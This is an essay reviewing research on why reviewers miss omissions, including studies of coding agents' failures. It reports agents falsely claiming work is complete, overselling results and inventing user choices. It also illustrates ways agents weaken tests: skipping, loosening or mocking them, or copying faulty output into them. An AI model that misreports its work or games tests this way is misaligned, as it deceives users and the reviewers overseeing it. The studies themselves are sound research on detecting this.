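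In *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, Lanubile and Calefato (2004) had 43 graduate students use either a procedure that guided them through the reading or a focused checklist written from a particular perspective. The procedure was not detectably more effective or efficient, and the students accepted the checklist more readily. Perhaps a narrow focus provides most of the benefit. If so, a reviewer might do nearly as well with a few specific questions as with a full set of derived tests.

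### Missing checks in code review

Most code review today is less formal than these inspections, and often consists of one or two colleagues reading a change on screen. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz and colleagues ran an online experiment with 146 participants, 105 of whom reported at least three years of professional experience. The participants reviewed code that did not handle its input safely, a weakness similar to the missing checks in the spacecraft software. They found the weakness more easily when a possible attack was visible.

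Many of those who missed the problem found it after the researchers warned them that it existed. They could evidently recognize it but hadn't been looking for it, though a second look at the code might also have helped. Even after the warning, 60 of the 146 participants did not find the problem.

*Less is More* (2022), a follow-up by Braz and colleagues, tested a gentler prompt with 150 participants. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers had tailored it to the change under review. This counts somewhat against the idea that reviewers need a specific list. However, the request to focus on security may already have brought the right questions to mind, leaving the list little to add. A list might still help with a less familiar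 concern such as an audit log, which a reviewer told only to be careful might never think of.

### When an agent wrote the code

The methods Basili and Selby compared would differ in much the same way on the refund task. A code reader who checked the agent's work against the eight requirements could catch both the missing audit log and the stubbed fraud check. A functional tester would also find the missing log, but would expose the stub only by trying a refund that should be blocked. A structural tester could run every line of the stub with one ordinary refund and learn nothing about either omission. If an agent writes its tests from the code it has just produced, those tests are likely to have the same weakness.

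Program size is probably a bigger obstacle to applying these results than the use of students. At Lucent the professionals found fewer faults than the students had, but scenarios did better in both groups. The programs in Basili and Selby's experiment had at most 365 lines, and participants spent about three hours on each. An agent can produce far more code than that in an afternoon, and few developers will work out by hand what every part of it does. Functional testing may scale better, because the effort depends more on the number of requirements than on the number of lines.

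The written specification matters even more. Basili and Selby's participants all received one, whereas a developer may give an agent a few sentences and add more requirements over a long conversation. Someone has to gather these requirements into a list before anyone can check the work against them. If the request was vague from the start, the reviewer is in much the same position as the people who inspected requirements. Even the best student teams in the table found little more than half of the known faults.

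Agents' omissions may also differ from those of human programmers. Glass's examples are mostly conditions and resets that someone forgot in a complicated system. Agents forget these too, but they also drop whole requirements and put stubs in place of working functions. A dropped requirement should be easier to find than a missing condition, if the reviewer goes through the list of requirements. A stub may be harder, because a reviewer who looks for the fraud check will find a function with the right name. The inspection experiments didn't test for such stubs, and their reviewers didn't start with a message from the author saying that everything was done.

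## Experiments on people checking automated and AI-written work

People who monitor automated systems, much like developers who start from an agent's report, have to notice whatever the system fails to flag. Long before coding agents existed, psychologists used simulated cockpits to measure how well people do this.

### A monitoring aid that misses events

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft, half of them with an automated monitoring aid and half without. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the task. Students used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. The aid correctly announced most of the 100 such events and told the student what to do, but it gave no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for another six. The map and gauges were always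 right.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) cites published results in which students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it failed to flag, while students without the aid missed 3%.

Automation researchers call these misses "omission errors", but the term refers to a person's failure to act, not to something missing from a piece of work. Anyone who looked at the screen could see the gauge in its red zone. The experiment therefore shows that an incomplete aid makes people watch less carefully, but it doesn't show that absences are hard to see. The developer in the refund task is worse off because nothing signals that the audit log is missing.

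The researchers had warned the students that the aid could miss events, and the students underestimated it, thinking on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who missed more events tended to agree that the aid let them hand over responsibility for watching. The students had some reason to rely on it, because those with the aid responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events overall, compared with 84 for those without it.

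Wrong instructions misled the students more often than missing ones did. On average, the students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), even though the map or gauges contradicted them.

In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies: some students worked in pairs, some learned about both kinds of error beforehand, and some saw the word "Verify" with every instruction. Learning about the errors reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed, but none of the remedies reduced the number of unannounced events they missed. The "Verify" prompt could hardly have helped with these events, because it appeared only when the aid gave an instruction. A warning attached to each statement in an agent's work report would have the same limitation.

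### Clinicians checking AI-written text

There is more direct evidence about gaps in AI-written work from medicine, where many doctors now use AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a draft note for the doctor to check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in such notes.

*For the record*, a review of these tools, suggests that omissions may be especially hard for clinicians to spot because they have to notice what is absent. The most direct comparison, an experiment in which Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors for physicians to find, does not support this. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Most of the errors that reviewers miss may still be omissions, because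 there are more of them to begin with.

AI reviewers seem to be especially weak at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues had language models score pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. Across eight versions of the reviewer, the flawed note scored lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. A developer who asks a second model whether anything is missing can't assume that it will do better than a person.

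People are better at detecting omissions that leave a visible trace. In a study by Shen and colleagues (2026, also summarized by Fox and colleagues), twelve radiologists found an average of 62% of missing words, with individual rates ranging from 42% to 92%. A missing word can make a sentence read oddly, so a reader may notice it without consulting anything else.

### Marking what the output left out

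One way to help reviewers is to show them which parts of the source the output doesn't use. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes an interface that puts a summary beside the testimony and points out facts the summary lacks. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a similar tool for medical summaries. It marks source sentences that a language model judges important and probably missing from the summary, as well as summary sentences that the source may not support.

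Three clinicians, who also co-authored the paper, each reviewed 25 summaries of consultations or hospital stays. With the source in front of them, they highlighted important content that each summary lacked and edited the summary. The omissions were the AI summarizer's own, not planted by the researchers. Another model had identified them by comparing the source, the summary and a human-written reference summary.

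Without the marks, the clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the omissions. They removed or rewrote 47% of the sentences with unsupported content, so there is again little sign that omissions were harder to catch, although highlighting and editing are different measures. Individually, the three clinicians highlighted 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions. Only about 15% of the sentences they highlighted were on the model's list of omissions, so they may have noticed some of the omissions they didn't highlight but judged them unimportant.

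With the marks, 79.0% of the omissions counted as brought to the reviewer's attention, and review time was unchanged at about 11 minutes per summary. But this figure includes every omission that the tool marked, even if the clinician disagreed with the mark or didn't notice it. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose to 60.3%, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.08). In an automated check of the edited summaries, editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without the marks, so there is no evidence that the marks led clinicians to repair more omissions.

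A similar display for the refund task would mark each requirement with no corresponding code. It should show that the audit log is missing, but it could easily miss the stubbed fraud check.

### Programmers checking a coding agent

Few experiments have had people check a coding agent's work. In one, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew at least basic Python each delegated six small functions to an agent. The researchers controlled the agent's first version so that two functions were correct, two had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and two had a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants could reopen the requirements, read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers told them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

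They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. The table shows how far each review got.

| Where the review ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Further checks were general, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the participant didn't recognize it | 5 |
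| The participant recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

One task was to add up a member's charges, and the defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. When participants asked the agent to check its own code, they often didn't say what might be wrong, so the request was just another general check.

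Participants were rarely aware of what they had missed. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Python skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to go beyond the required checks, but they recognized the defect more often. Practice may account for part of the improvement. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The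 latter group had only six people.

The main results combine all the silent defects, so they don't show whether participants overlooked missing code more often than wrong code. The refund defect is hard to classify, since the total is wrong because a subtraction is missing. Success ranged from 8% to 75% across the six tasks. With so few tasks, comparing missing code with wrong code would mean little because the defects would differ in too many other ways.

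### Lack of a source or lack of time

Reviewers might miss omissions because they are in a hurry or have nothing to compare the work with, rather than because absence itself is hard to notice. The experiments on AI-written work are compatible with much of this explanation. Where the experiments allow a comparison, people were about as bad at catching omissions as at catching wrong content. They should have done worse on omissions if absence were the main obstacle.

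But lack of a source can't be the whole explanation. The clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues had the source and still missed about half of the omissions, and the programmers could open the requirements at any time. Neither experiment had a group without the source, so we can't tell from them how much having it helped.

Time probably matters more. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of the difference must be time spent fixing the code. Participants also chose when to move on, and one said the tasks felt low-stakes, so the shorter reviews may reflect a lack of motivation as much as a lack of time. Developers do report being short of time at work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line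 review could not keep up with the code agents generate, and 63% said they compared the agent's output with the requirements.

The laboratory findings about absence may still apply at an earlier stage, when a reviewer decides what to check. In more than half of the failed reviews in the programming experiment, reviewers used only the supplied checks or general ones. A reviewer who doesn't think of refunds won't test them, however much time they have. But reviewers can also fail to think of the right test for code that is present but wrong, and the experiment can't separate the two problems.

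*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) proposes an experiment in which developers review agents' changes with the diff alone, or with the diff plus the original prompt, a short rationale or the full session record. The researchers plan to measure the defects found, false alarms, acceptance decisions and review time. Comparing the diff alone with the diff plus the prompt would show how much seeing the original request helps reviewers.

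To test whether absence itself makes omissions hard to notice, an experiment would also need to plant omissions and commission errors of similar importance in the code changes, and give some reviewers more time than others. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) already includes 34 code changes that each lack a known piece, along with 37 correct ones. Researchers would still need to create matching changes in which the same piece is present but wrong. For the refund service, one version would have no audit log and another would have a log that records the wrong member of staff. If absence itself is hard to notice, reviewers should find the wrong name more often than the missing log, even with the requirements beside them and plenty of time.

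## Evidence from real coding sessions

Researchers have studied logs of real coding sessions, which some developers publish with their code, to find out how often agents leave out parts of ordinary tasks.

### What the logs contain

*SWE-chat*, from a team at Stanford University, collects coding sessions from developers who installed Entire.io's logging tool and agreed to make their logs public. The tool saves the developer's prompts and the agent's replies and tool calls. It also links each session to the resulting commit (a saved set of code changes) and marks which lines the agent wrote. The first release, in April 2026, had nearly 6,000 sessions from 205 code repositories. By September it had almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with about 2 million tool calls.

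These developers are early adopters working in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. The data also leaves out some failures, because a session's log never reaches the public repository if the developer abandons everything the agent produced. The Stanford team had a language model rate the success of each session from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. If these missing sessions made up 20% of the total and each deserved a zero, the true average would be 58.6.

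Another source is SpecStory, a tool that exports chats with coding agents as text files. Some developers commit these files to public repositories, where researchers can find them. Most of the files come from sessions inside a code editor such as Cursor, whereas most SWE-chat sessions used an agent run from the command line.

### Breakdowns that developers objected to

Tang and colleagues combined 14,789 SpecStory sessions with 5,785 from SWE-chat. A language model read each session and listed the breakdowns, which were points where the agent departed from what the developer said or meant and the developer objected. A second pass discarded every breakdown that the quoted conversation did not support, which left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

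| Type of breakdown | Share of breakdowns |
|---|---|
| The agent violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| It reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| It misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.56% |
| It did more than the developer had asked | 10.20% |
| It ran a malformed command or tool call | 2.87% |

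The shares add up to more than 100% because a breakdown can belong to several types. In 27.56% of the inaccurate reports, the agent had also violated an explicit constraint, for example by reporting a condition as met when a required item was missing. These cases make up about 6% of all breakdowns and are probably the study's closest count of silent omissions.

Asking the agent to check its work doesn't always help. In one session, a developer asked an agent to verify "task 211" again, item by item, and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and the whole chain was complete. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column to store it.

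The second pass may have removed some real omissions. It discarded 13,778 items, about 36% of them because the agent might have done the supposedly missing work outside the visible chat. This rule was sensible, since many agent tools don't include file edits and commands in the exported conversation. For the same reason, a log without a full action record is poor evidence that the agent did nothing.

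Inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of breakdowns between February 2025 and April 2026, but it may not have become more common, because breakdowns overall became less frequent per user message. The growth may also partly reflect a shift toward command-line sessions, which were concentrated in the later months and had a higher share of inaccurate self-reporting (26.66%) than editor sessions (20.36%). Within each session type, the upward trend remained but was no longer statistically significant.

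### What the disputed claims got wrong

Yang and colleagues examined the false reports more closely. They started from 1,221 annotations that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting, so the two studies are not independent. They kept cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error, and could classify 339 claims.

Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated the success of the task. In the largest group, 110 claims (32.4% of the total), the agent said that everything was done when a required part was missing or an instance of the problem remained. In another 71, the agent promised behaviour under some condition that the code didn't handle, and in 56 it treated a smaller result, such as a successful build, as proof that the feature worked. Two claims belong to more than one of these groups. The remaining categories were misreported observations,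 faulty technical explanations and evidence credited to the wrong thing.

The completeness and conditions groups can both contain silent omissions. One agent had to ensure that a database had the same indexes whether its tables were new, rebuilt or recovered. It reported "All tasks complete" after two relevant tests passed. But if a table already had a certain kind of key, the code returned before checking the indexes. Glass found similar missing logic in aircraft software, but here the agent also claimed that the work was complete.

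In a longer case, a user asked an agent to update a pull request from a contributor's fork, a separate copy of the project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". The user then pointed out that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent checked the branch settings and pushed again under the name it expected, but nothing changed. It then found that it had been pushing to the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the fork. It connected to the fork, pushed the merged changes there, and confirmed that the pull request now contained them and could merge cleanly. The code and tests had been fine, but the agent hadn't delivered the work where the user had specified.

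In another case, a user reported that a program was failing because its database tables didn't exist. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them and assured the user that the tables would now exist before anything tried to read them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only after that, and found that it split the database instructions into chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk began with one, so the new calls ran without creating any tables.

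Dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, because a few long cases raised the averages. In the slowest tenth of cases, the agent worked for more than 32 minutes. These times leave out the gaps in which the user was reading, testing or typing, so they understate the time users spent. But they include finishing the missing work, some of which the agent would have had to do anyway.

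Yang and colleagues also labelled 40% of user messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 18% in a random sample from other sessions. Excluding the first complaint in each case, the figure was still 31%. Some of this dissatisfaction was presumably with the broken software and would have occurred even if the agent had reported the problem honestly.

### Two estimates of how often reports are wrong

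To estimate how common false reports are, Yang and colleagues drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and took one work report from each where they could. Of the 435 reports they kept, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that contradicted the record or went beyond what it established, and 100 of those contained more than one. One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels. They didn't count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent hadn't tested it, and when evidence was missing they treated the report as having no unfaithful claims, so the true share could be higher.

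The research group Transluce reported a much smaller number in August 2026. It examined 8,600 sessions, from SWE-chat and its own use of coding agents, for overselling, which it defined as making the work look materially better, more complete or more thoroughly verified than the evidence supports. Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, a figure that *SWE-chat* also reports.

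The two results are compatible, mainly because severity is a much stricter test. Transluce counted overselling as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. Inventing a test result could qualify, as could falsely describing a change already running in production. An honest mistake, such as misreading a log, did not count as flagrant. Yang and colleagues made no exception for honest mistakes, so the agent that miscounted the pending to-do files made an unfaithful claim by their standard, though hardly a severe one by Transluce's.

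In a case that Transluce did consider severe, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned feature, but a broken tool returned blank answers to all sixteen of its questions. The agent wrote down choices the user had never made and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The user was confused about where the answers had come from.

The numbers also differ because the studies used different judging methods. Transluce used a language model as the judge and had a second model argue against every severe verdict, because it particularly wanted to avoid false alarms. Yang and colleagues had human annotators check reports claim by claim. The reports they used to test an automated detector averaged nearly six checkable claims, and one bad claim was enough to count the whole report as bad.

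Transluce judged whole sessions, which can contain many reports, while Yang and colleagues judged one report per session. With the same threshold and equally good judges, Transluce's rate should have been at least as high, so the difference in units does not explain why it was lower.

Neither figure measures how often agents silently omit work. The 37% includes wrong explanations of why a program failed, which may be unrelated to missing work. It also excludes reports that don't mention missing work but make no false claim.

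### Brief reports and misleading ones

Reports also leave out most of what an agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the agent's final message with the log of its tool calls in 5,115 SWE-chat sessions. On average, the message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims.

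Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call the unmentioned share "omission", by which they mean work that the agent did but didn't mention, not work that it left undone. The two can vary independently. The refund agent could have opened 40 files, run 20 commands and written: "Requirements 1 to 5 work. The fraud check is a stub, there is no audit log, and I skipped a failing test." This report would mention very few of the agent's actions but tell the developer almost everything that matters. A list of all 60 actions would be a far more complete history, but the developer could read it all without noticing that none of them created an audit log.

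The share of actions the agent left out of its report was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed its code than in other sessions. A short report therefore does little to warn that the work went badly.

The researchers also tried to measure false claims, but their method failed its validation check. They used a language model to decide whether the log supported a claim when simple matching rules couldn't. To check the model's labels, they judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing them. The model labeled 67% of the claims as supported, whereas the researchers found support for only 36%. Agreement beyond chance was weak (a Cohen's kappa of 0.185, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The model labeled 37 claims as supported that the researchers judged unsupported, while the reverse was true of only seven.

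Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's overall estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported. The estimate should not be taken to confirm the 37% found by Yang and colleagues, which in any case counts reports, not claims. The hand-checked examples are still informative. In one, the agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, the agent announced a new pull request, but the log contained no command to create one.

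When agents departed from their stated plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the work. The researchers reduced the plan, log and report to sequences of action types and measured how much of the report's sequence appeared, in order, in the plan and in the log. Suppose an agent plans to read, edit and test, but reads, edits and edits again. If it reports editing and testing, the plan contains all of the report's sequence and the log contains half, so the report scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in favour of the plan.

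Part of this result follows from how the score is defined. The score can favour the plan only when the agent departs from it, because if the agent carries out every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan must also be in the log. The finding is consistent with agents reporting planned steps that they skipped, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

A better test of a report is whether readers can learn what they need from it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested this in a controlled study of 37 programming tasks. They wrote 4,799 questions about matters such as failures, progress and risks, and had a language model answer them. The model scored 52.0% when it had only the user's instructions and the agent's accumulated reports, and 92.7% when it had the full record. The agents scored 93.6% when asked directly, so they could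 have supplied most of the missing information.

Some missing facts don't matter to a supervisor, but the gap was still about 36 points on questions that two other models both rated relevant to supervision. In one case, an agent working on the web framework Django found that changing a password could cause a server error for some users on another device, but its progress reports didn't explain this.

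Length explains only some of the problem. Reports rewritten with access to the full record, but no longer than the originals, scored about eight points higher. This suggests agents could choose better what to include, though a short report will always leave out a good deal. Two human annotators reviewed a sample of the missing facts and judged that, for more than half, the original report had mentioned the right subject but without enough detail to answer the question.

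### What the developers of the models report

AI companies also describe their models' behaviour in system cards, safety documents published with a release. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that, in an automated audit, the model was less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim to have completed a task. The company's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a related measure, the rate of dishonest code summaries. According to Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency that reviewed the card, this rate was 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

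*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarizes a less reassuring part of the same June card, its account of 886 real sessions inside Anthropic. The recurring failures included presenting guesses as facts and skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort. A model can improve greatly on a test of honest summaries and still fail in these ways, particularly if its users give it harder work than they gave earlier models.

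OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reports that in coding tasks the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the version called GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 0.251% of real coding tasks by OpenAI employees, or about one in 400. An action counted only if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object to it. The examples include uploads of sensitive data to unapproved services as well as invented research results, so the figure is not a rate of false completion claims. Like Transluce's count of severe cases, it probably excludes most premature claims that a feature was done.

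The cards therefore don't show whether false completion claims are becoming more or less common across the industry. The type of work also matters. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research often gives agents very difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, and lets them run unsupervised for long periods. Greenblatt thinks this makes overselling and similar problems more common and more visible than in typical use.

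### Omissions that nobody noticed

The most serious bias in these studies is that they start from complaints, and nobody complains about an omission they haven't noticed. If the refund session were in SWE-chat and the developer had accepted the work, neither Tang and colleagues' count of breakdowns nor Yang and colleagues' taxonomy would include it. Even if an accountant later asked about the missing audit log, the question would probably not be in the original session's record.

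This bias affects the kinds of omission in the data as well as their number. In the two long cases above, the user saw a conflict warning or an error message. A missing audit log or a stubbed fraud check gives no such signal. The taxonomy also includes only cases where the agent admitted its mistake, so it leaves out disputes where the agent kept insisting the work was complete. For both reasons, the finding that 32.4% of disputed claims overstated completeness is weak evidence of what share of all reporting errors involve missing work.

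The random sample of 435 reports didn't depend on complaints, but it would still miss some omissions. Annotators could mark the refund agent's "all done" as unfaithful. If the agent had instead listed only the five features it built, its report would not count towards the 37%.

Transluce's language-model judges could sometimes detect what the team called lying by omission, but only by checking the entire session. The team chose not to measure laziness, partly because it was hard to prove that an agent had neglected something.

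Developers also rarely specify everything at the start, as Tang and colleagues point out, so a researcher who finds no audit log in a session may be unable to tell whether the developer wanted one.

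## Deleted, skipped and loosened tests in code changes by agents

Public code changes can show how often agents weaken tests, as the refund agent did when it skipped a failing test instead of fixing the double payment.

### Ways to weaken a test

The simplest way to get rid of a failing test is to delete it:

```
-def test_repeated_request_pays_once():
-    assert payouts_after_two_requests() == 1
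```

This is legitimate when the behaviour no longer exists. If the shop stops offering partial refunds, the tests for partial refunds should go too.

A skip marker leaves the test in the file but stops it from running:

```
+@pytest.mark.skip(reason="flaky")
 def test_repeated_request_pays_once():
```

Developers have good reasons to skip a test that needs a service or operating system the test machine lacks. They also skip flaky tests, which pass or fail unpredictably, but an agent can label a test "flaky" even if it fails every time.

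An agent can also keep the test running and remove its assertion:

```
 result = refund(order, 20, staff)
-assert result.amount == 20
```

The test now fails only if the code crashes. Removing the line does no harm if a helper function already makes the same check.

A less obvious edit replaces an exact check with one that accepts anything that isn't empty:

```
-assert payouts(order) == [20]
+assert payouts(order)
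```

The new line passes even if the service pays the customer twice. Loose checks are appropriate when the exact output should vary, as with a randomly generated refund number.

Numerical tests often allow a small error, which an agent can widen:

```
-assert abs(refunded - 19.99) < 0.005
+assert abs(refunded - 19.99) < 5
```

Rounding can justify a slightly wider tolerance, but not one of five dollars on a twenty-dollar refund.

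The agent can also run the faulty code and copy its output into the test as the expected value:

```
-assert total_paid_back(order) == 20
+assert total_paid_back(order) == 40
```

The test now requires the double payment. The same edit would be correct if the requirement had changed, and developers sometimes deliberately record current output in tests before reorganizing old code. The diff looks the same in each case, so a reviewer has to know what the service is supposed to do.

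Finally, a mock can replace the code under test:

```
+refund = Mock(return_value=20)
 assert refund(order, 20, staff) == 20
```

The assertion now compares 20 with the 20 that the agent set in the mock. Unlike a mock of the payment gateway, this kind of mock has hardly any legitimate use.

### Tests in merged pull requests

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) found that pull requests with agent involvement deleted tests less often than others, which is evidence against the idea that agents routinely delete inconvenient tests. The researchers examined 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. In 18,375 of these, an agent had left a trace, such as its name on a branch or in a list of co-authors. The researchers treated the rest as human-authored, though some developers may have used an agent that left no trace.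 They compared the two groups within each project and adjusted for the size of the change.

In a typical project, 55.0% of agent-supported pull requests changed test code, compared with 45.8% of human-authored ones. The difference almost disappears when all the projects are pooled (60.1% against 59.4%), because agents did more of their work in projects that change tests less often. Agent-supported pull requests were more likely to add a test (by 7 to 10 percentage points) and less likely to modify an existing test (by 5 to 8 points) or delete one (by 1 to 4 points).

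Some deletions are unavoidable, because a change that removes a function usually has to remove its tests. To account for this, Milanese and colleagues used a program that reads code without running it and works out which functions each test calls. They counted a test as linked if it called, directly or through a helper, a function that the same pull request added, modified or deleted in the production code (the code that users run). For deleted tests, they analysed the version from before the merge. They separately analysed pull requests that changed only tests, because these had no production changes to link to.

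The table shows the estimated share of pull requests in a typical project that deleted at least one test of each kind.

| Kind of test | Human-authored | Agent-supported |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a production change | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| Unlinked, in a pull request that also changed production code | 7.2% | 4.6% |
| In a pull request that changed only tests | 8.1% | 4.6% |

The gap is smallest for linked tests, which suggests that agents delete tests mainly when the change requires it. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the researchers didn't check whether the linked functions had been removed.

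Most of the difference in test deletion between human-authored and agent-supported pull requests comes from large changes. Among pull requests of 1,000 changed lines that touched both production code and tests, an estimated 14.2% of human-authored ones deleted an unlinked test, against 9.2% of agent-supported ones. For linked tests, the gap was only 2.0 percentage points. Among test-only pull requests of 500 lines, the estimates were 22.2% for human-authored ones and 12.8% for agent-supported ones. Pull requests under 100 lines that changed both production code and tests rarely deleted tests in either group.

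Deleting fewer tests is not always better, because obsolete tests can accumulate. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues (2026) in which agents could repair failing tests. The agents did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour. Leaving such a test unchanged is also an omission, and it does not show up in the test results.

Milanese and colleagues also looked for modified tests that had lost every explicit check. They found 458 in agent-supported pull requests (0.79% of the tests modified there) and 1,658 in human-authored ones (0.49%). But a few projects accounted for most of these cases. In seven projects, agent-supported pull requests clearly removed all checks more often than human-authored ones, but the researchers estimated with a statistical model that they did so much less often in a typical project. Some of these edits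 may simply have moved the checks into helper functions. The researchers conclude that they can't tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do, which seems right.

The counts also don't distinguish subtler weakening from other edits. A test with a loosened assertion counts as modified. The more detailed analysis of assertions counts an edited assertion as one removal and one addition, so changing `== [20]` to a check for any non-empty list registers as adding an assertion. Agent-supported pull requests added assertions to 23.5% of the tests they modified, compared with 19.6% for human-authored ones. The higher rate could reflect stricter tests, looser ones or some of each. Among new tests, 6.4% of those in agent-supported pull requests had no explicit check, compared with 10.6% in human-authored ones.

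Counting whole test files reveals even less about what happened to the tests. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by five agents in fairly popular GitHub projects, and counted a pull request as including tests if it added or modified a test file. The share that included tests rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July, but the mix of agents also changed. All the January pull requests came from Devin, whose rate barely moved (31% to 34%). By July, more than two-thirds came from OpenAI's Codex, whose rate had risen from 31% in May to 58%.

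The refund pull request would count as including tests by this measure because adding the skip marker modified a test file. Deleting one of several tests in a file would also count, but deleting the whole file would not. Haque and colleagues did not assess the quality of the tests, so their figures show that agents increasingly edit test files, but not whether the software is better tested. Measuring that would require checking whether the tests detect faults, as mutation testing does.

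### Mocks in agents' commits

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) analysed more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among commits that added or changed test files, 36% of agent commits introduced a mock, compared with 26% of other commits. The gap was smaller within the same project. In 179 projects with at least 50 agent commits, the median rates were 36% for agents and 28% for others. In 282 projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, they were 27% and 24%, a difference the researchers considered negligible.

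To find mocks, Hora and Robbes searched the added lines for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". They checked 100 of the resulting commits by hand and confirmed 94. This method shows that a commit introduced a mock, but not whether the mock was appropriate. Even an appropriate mock can become misleading later, because the test can keep passing after the real component changes and no longer matches the mock.

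A project's written rules can sometimes be used to judge whether a mock is acceptable. The rules for agents in the browser-use project forbid mocking anything in tests except the language model. Hora and Robbes found five agent commits there that added mocks, and two of them did not seem to involve the language model. The instructions for Home Assistant, a home-automation project, call for mocks of external services, so many of the 61 agent commits with mocks there may have been following those instructions.

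Milanese and colleagues detected no difference in how often new tests created mocks (0.80% for agent-supported pull requests and 0.94% for human-authored ones). This result and Hora and Robbes's can both be right. Milanese and colleagues compared individual Java tests of the same length and left out mocks declared once for a whole group of tests. Hora and Robbes studied other languages and counted whole commits, and a commit that adds many tests has more chances to include a mock.

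### Tests that contradict the specification

A public diff rarely shows whether an agent could have made a test pass honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built tasks with no honest way to pass. They had a language model alter the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification. In the one-off version, the model changed one expected value, for example from the correct 2 to 3. In the conflicting version, it kept the correct check and added another that required a different result.

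The main instructions told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. An agent that followed these instructions would score zero, so any pass meant the agent had taken a shortcut. For the larger tasks, the researchers also ran the altered tests on the known correct solution and on the unchanged code, and discarded any test that either one passed.

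The original results, from October 2025, are now mainly of historical interest. On 349 tasks based on real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On 103 shorter programming problems, it passed 2.9% of the one-off versions.

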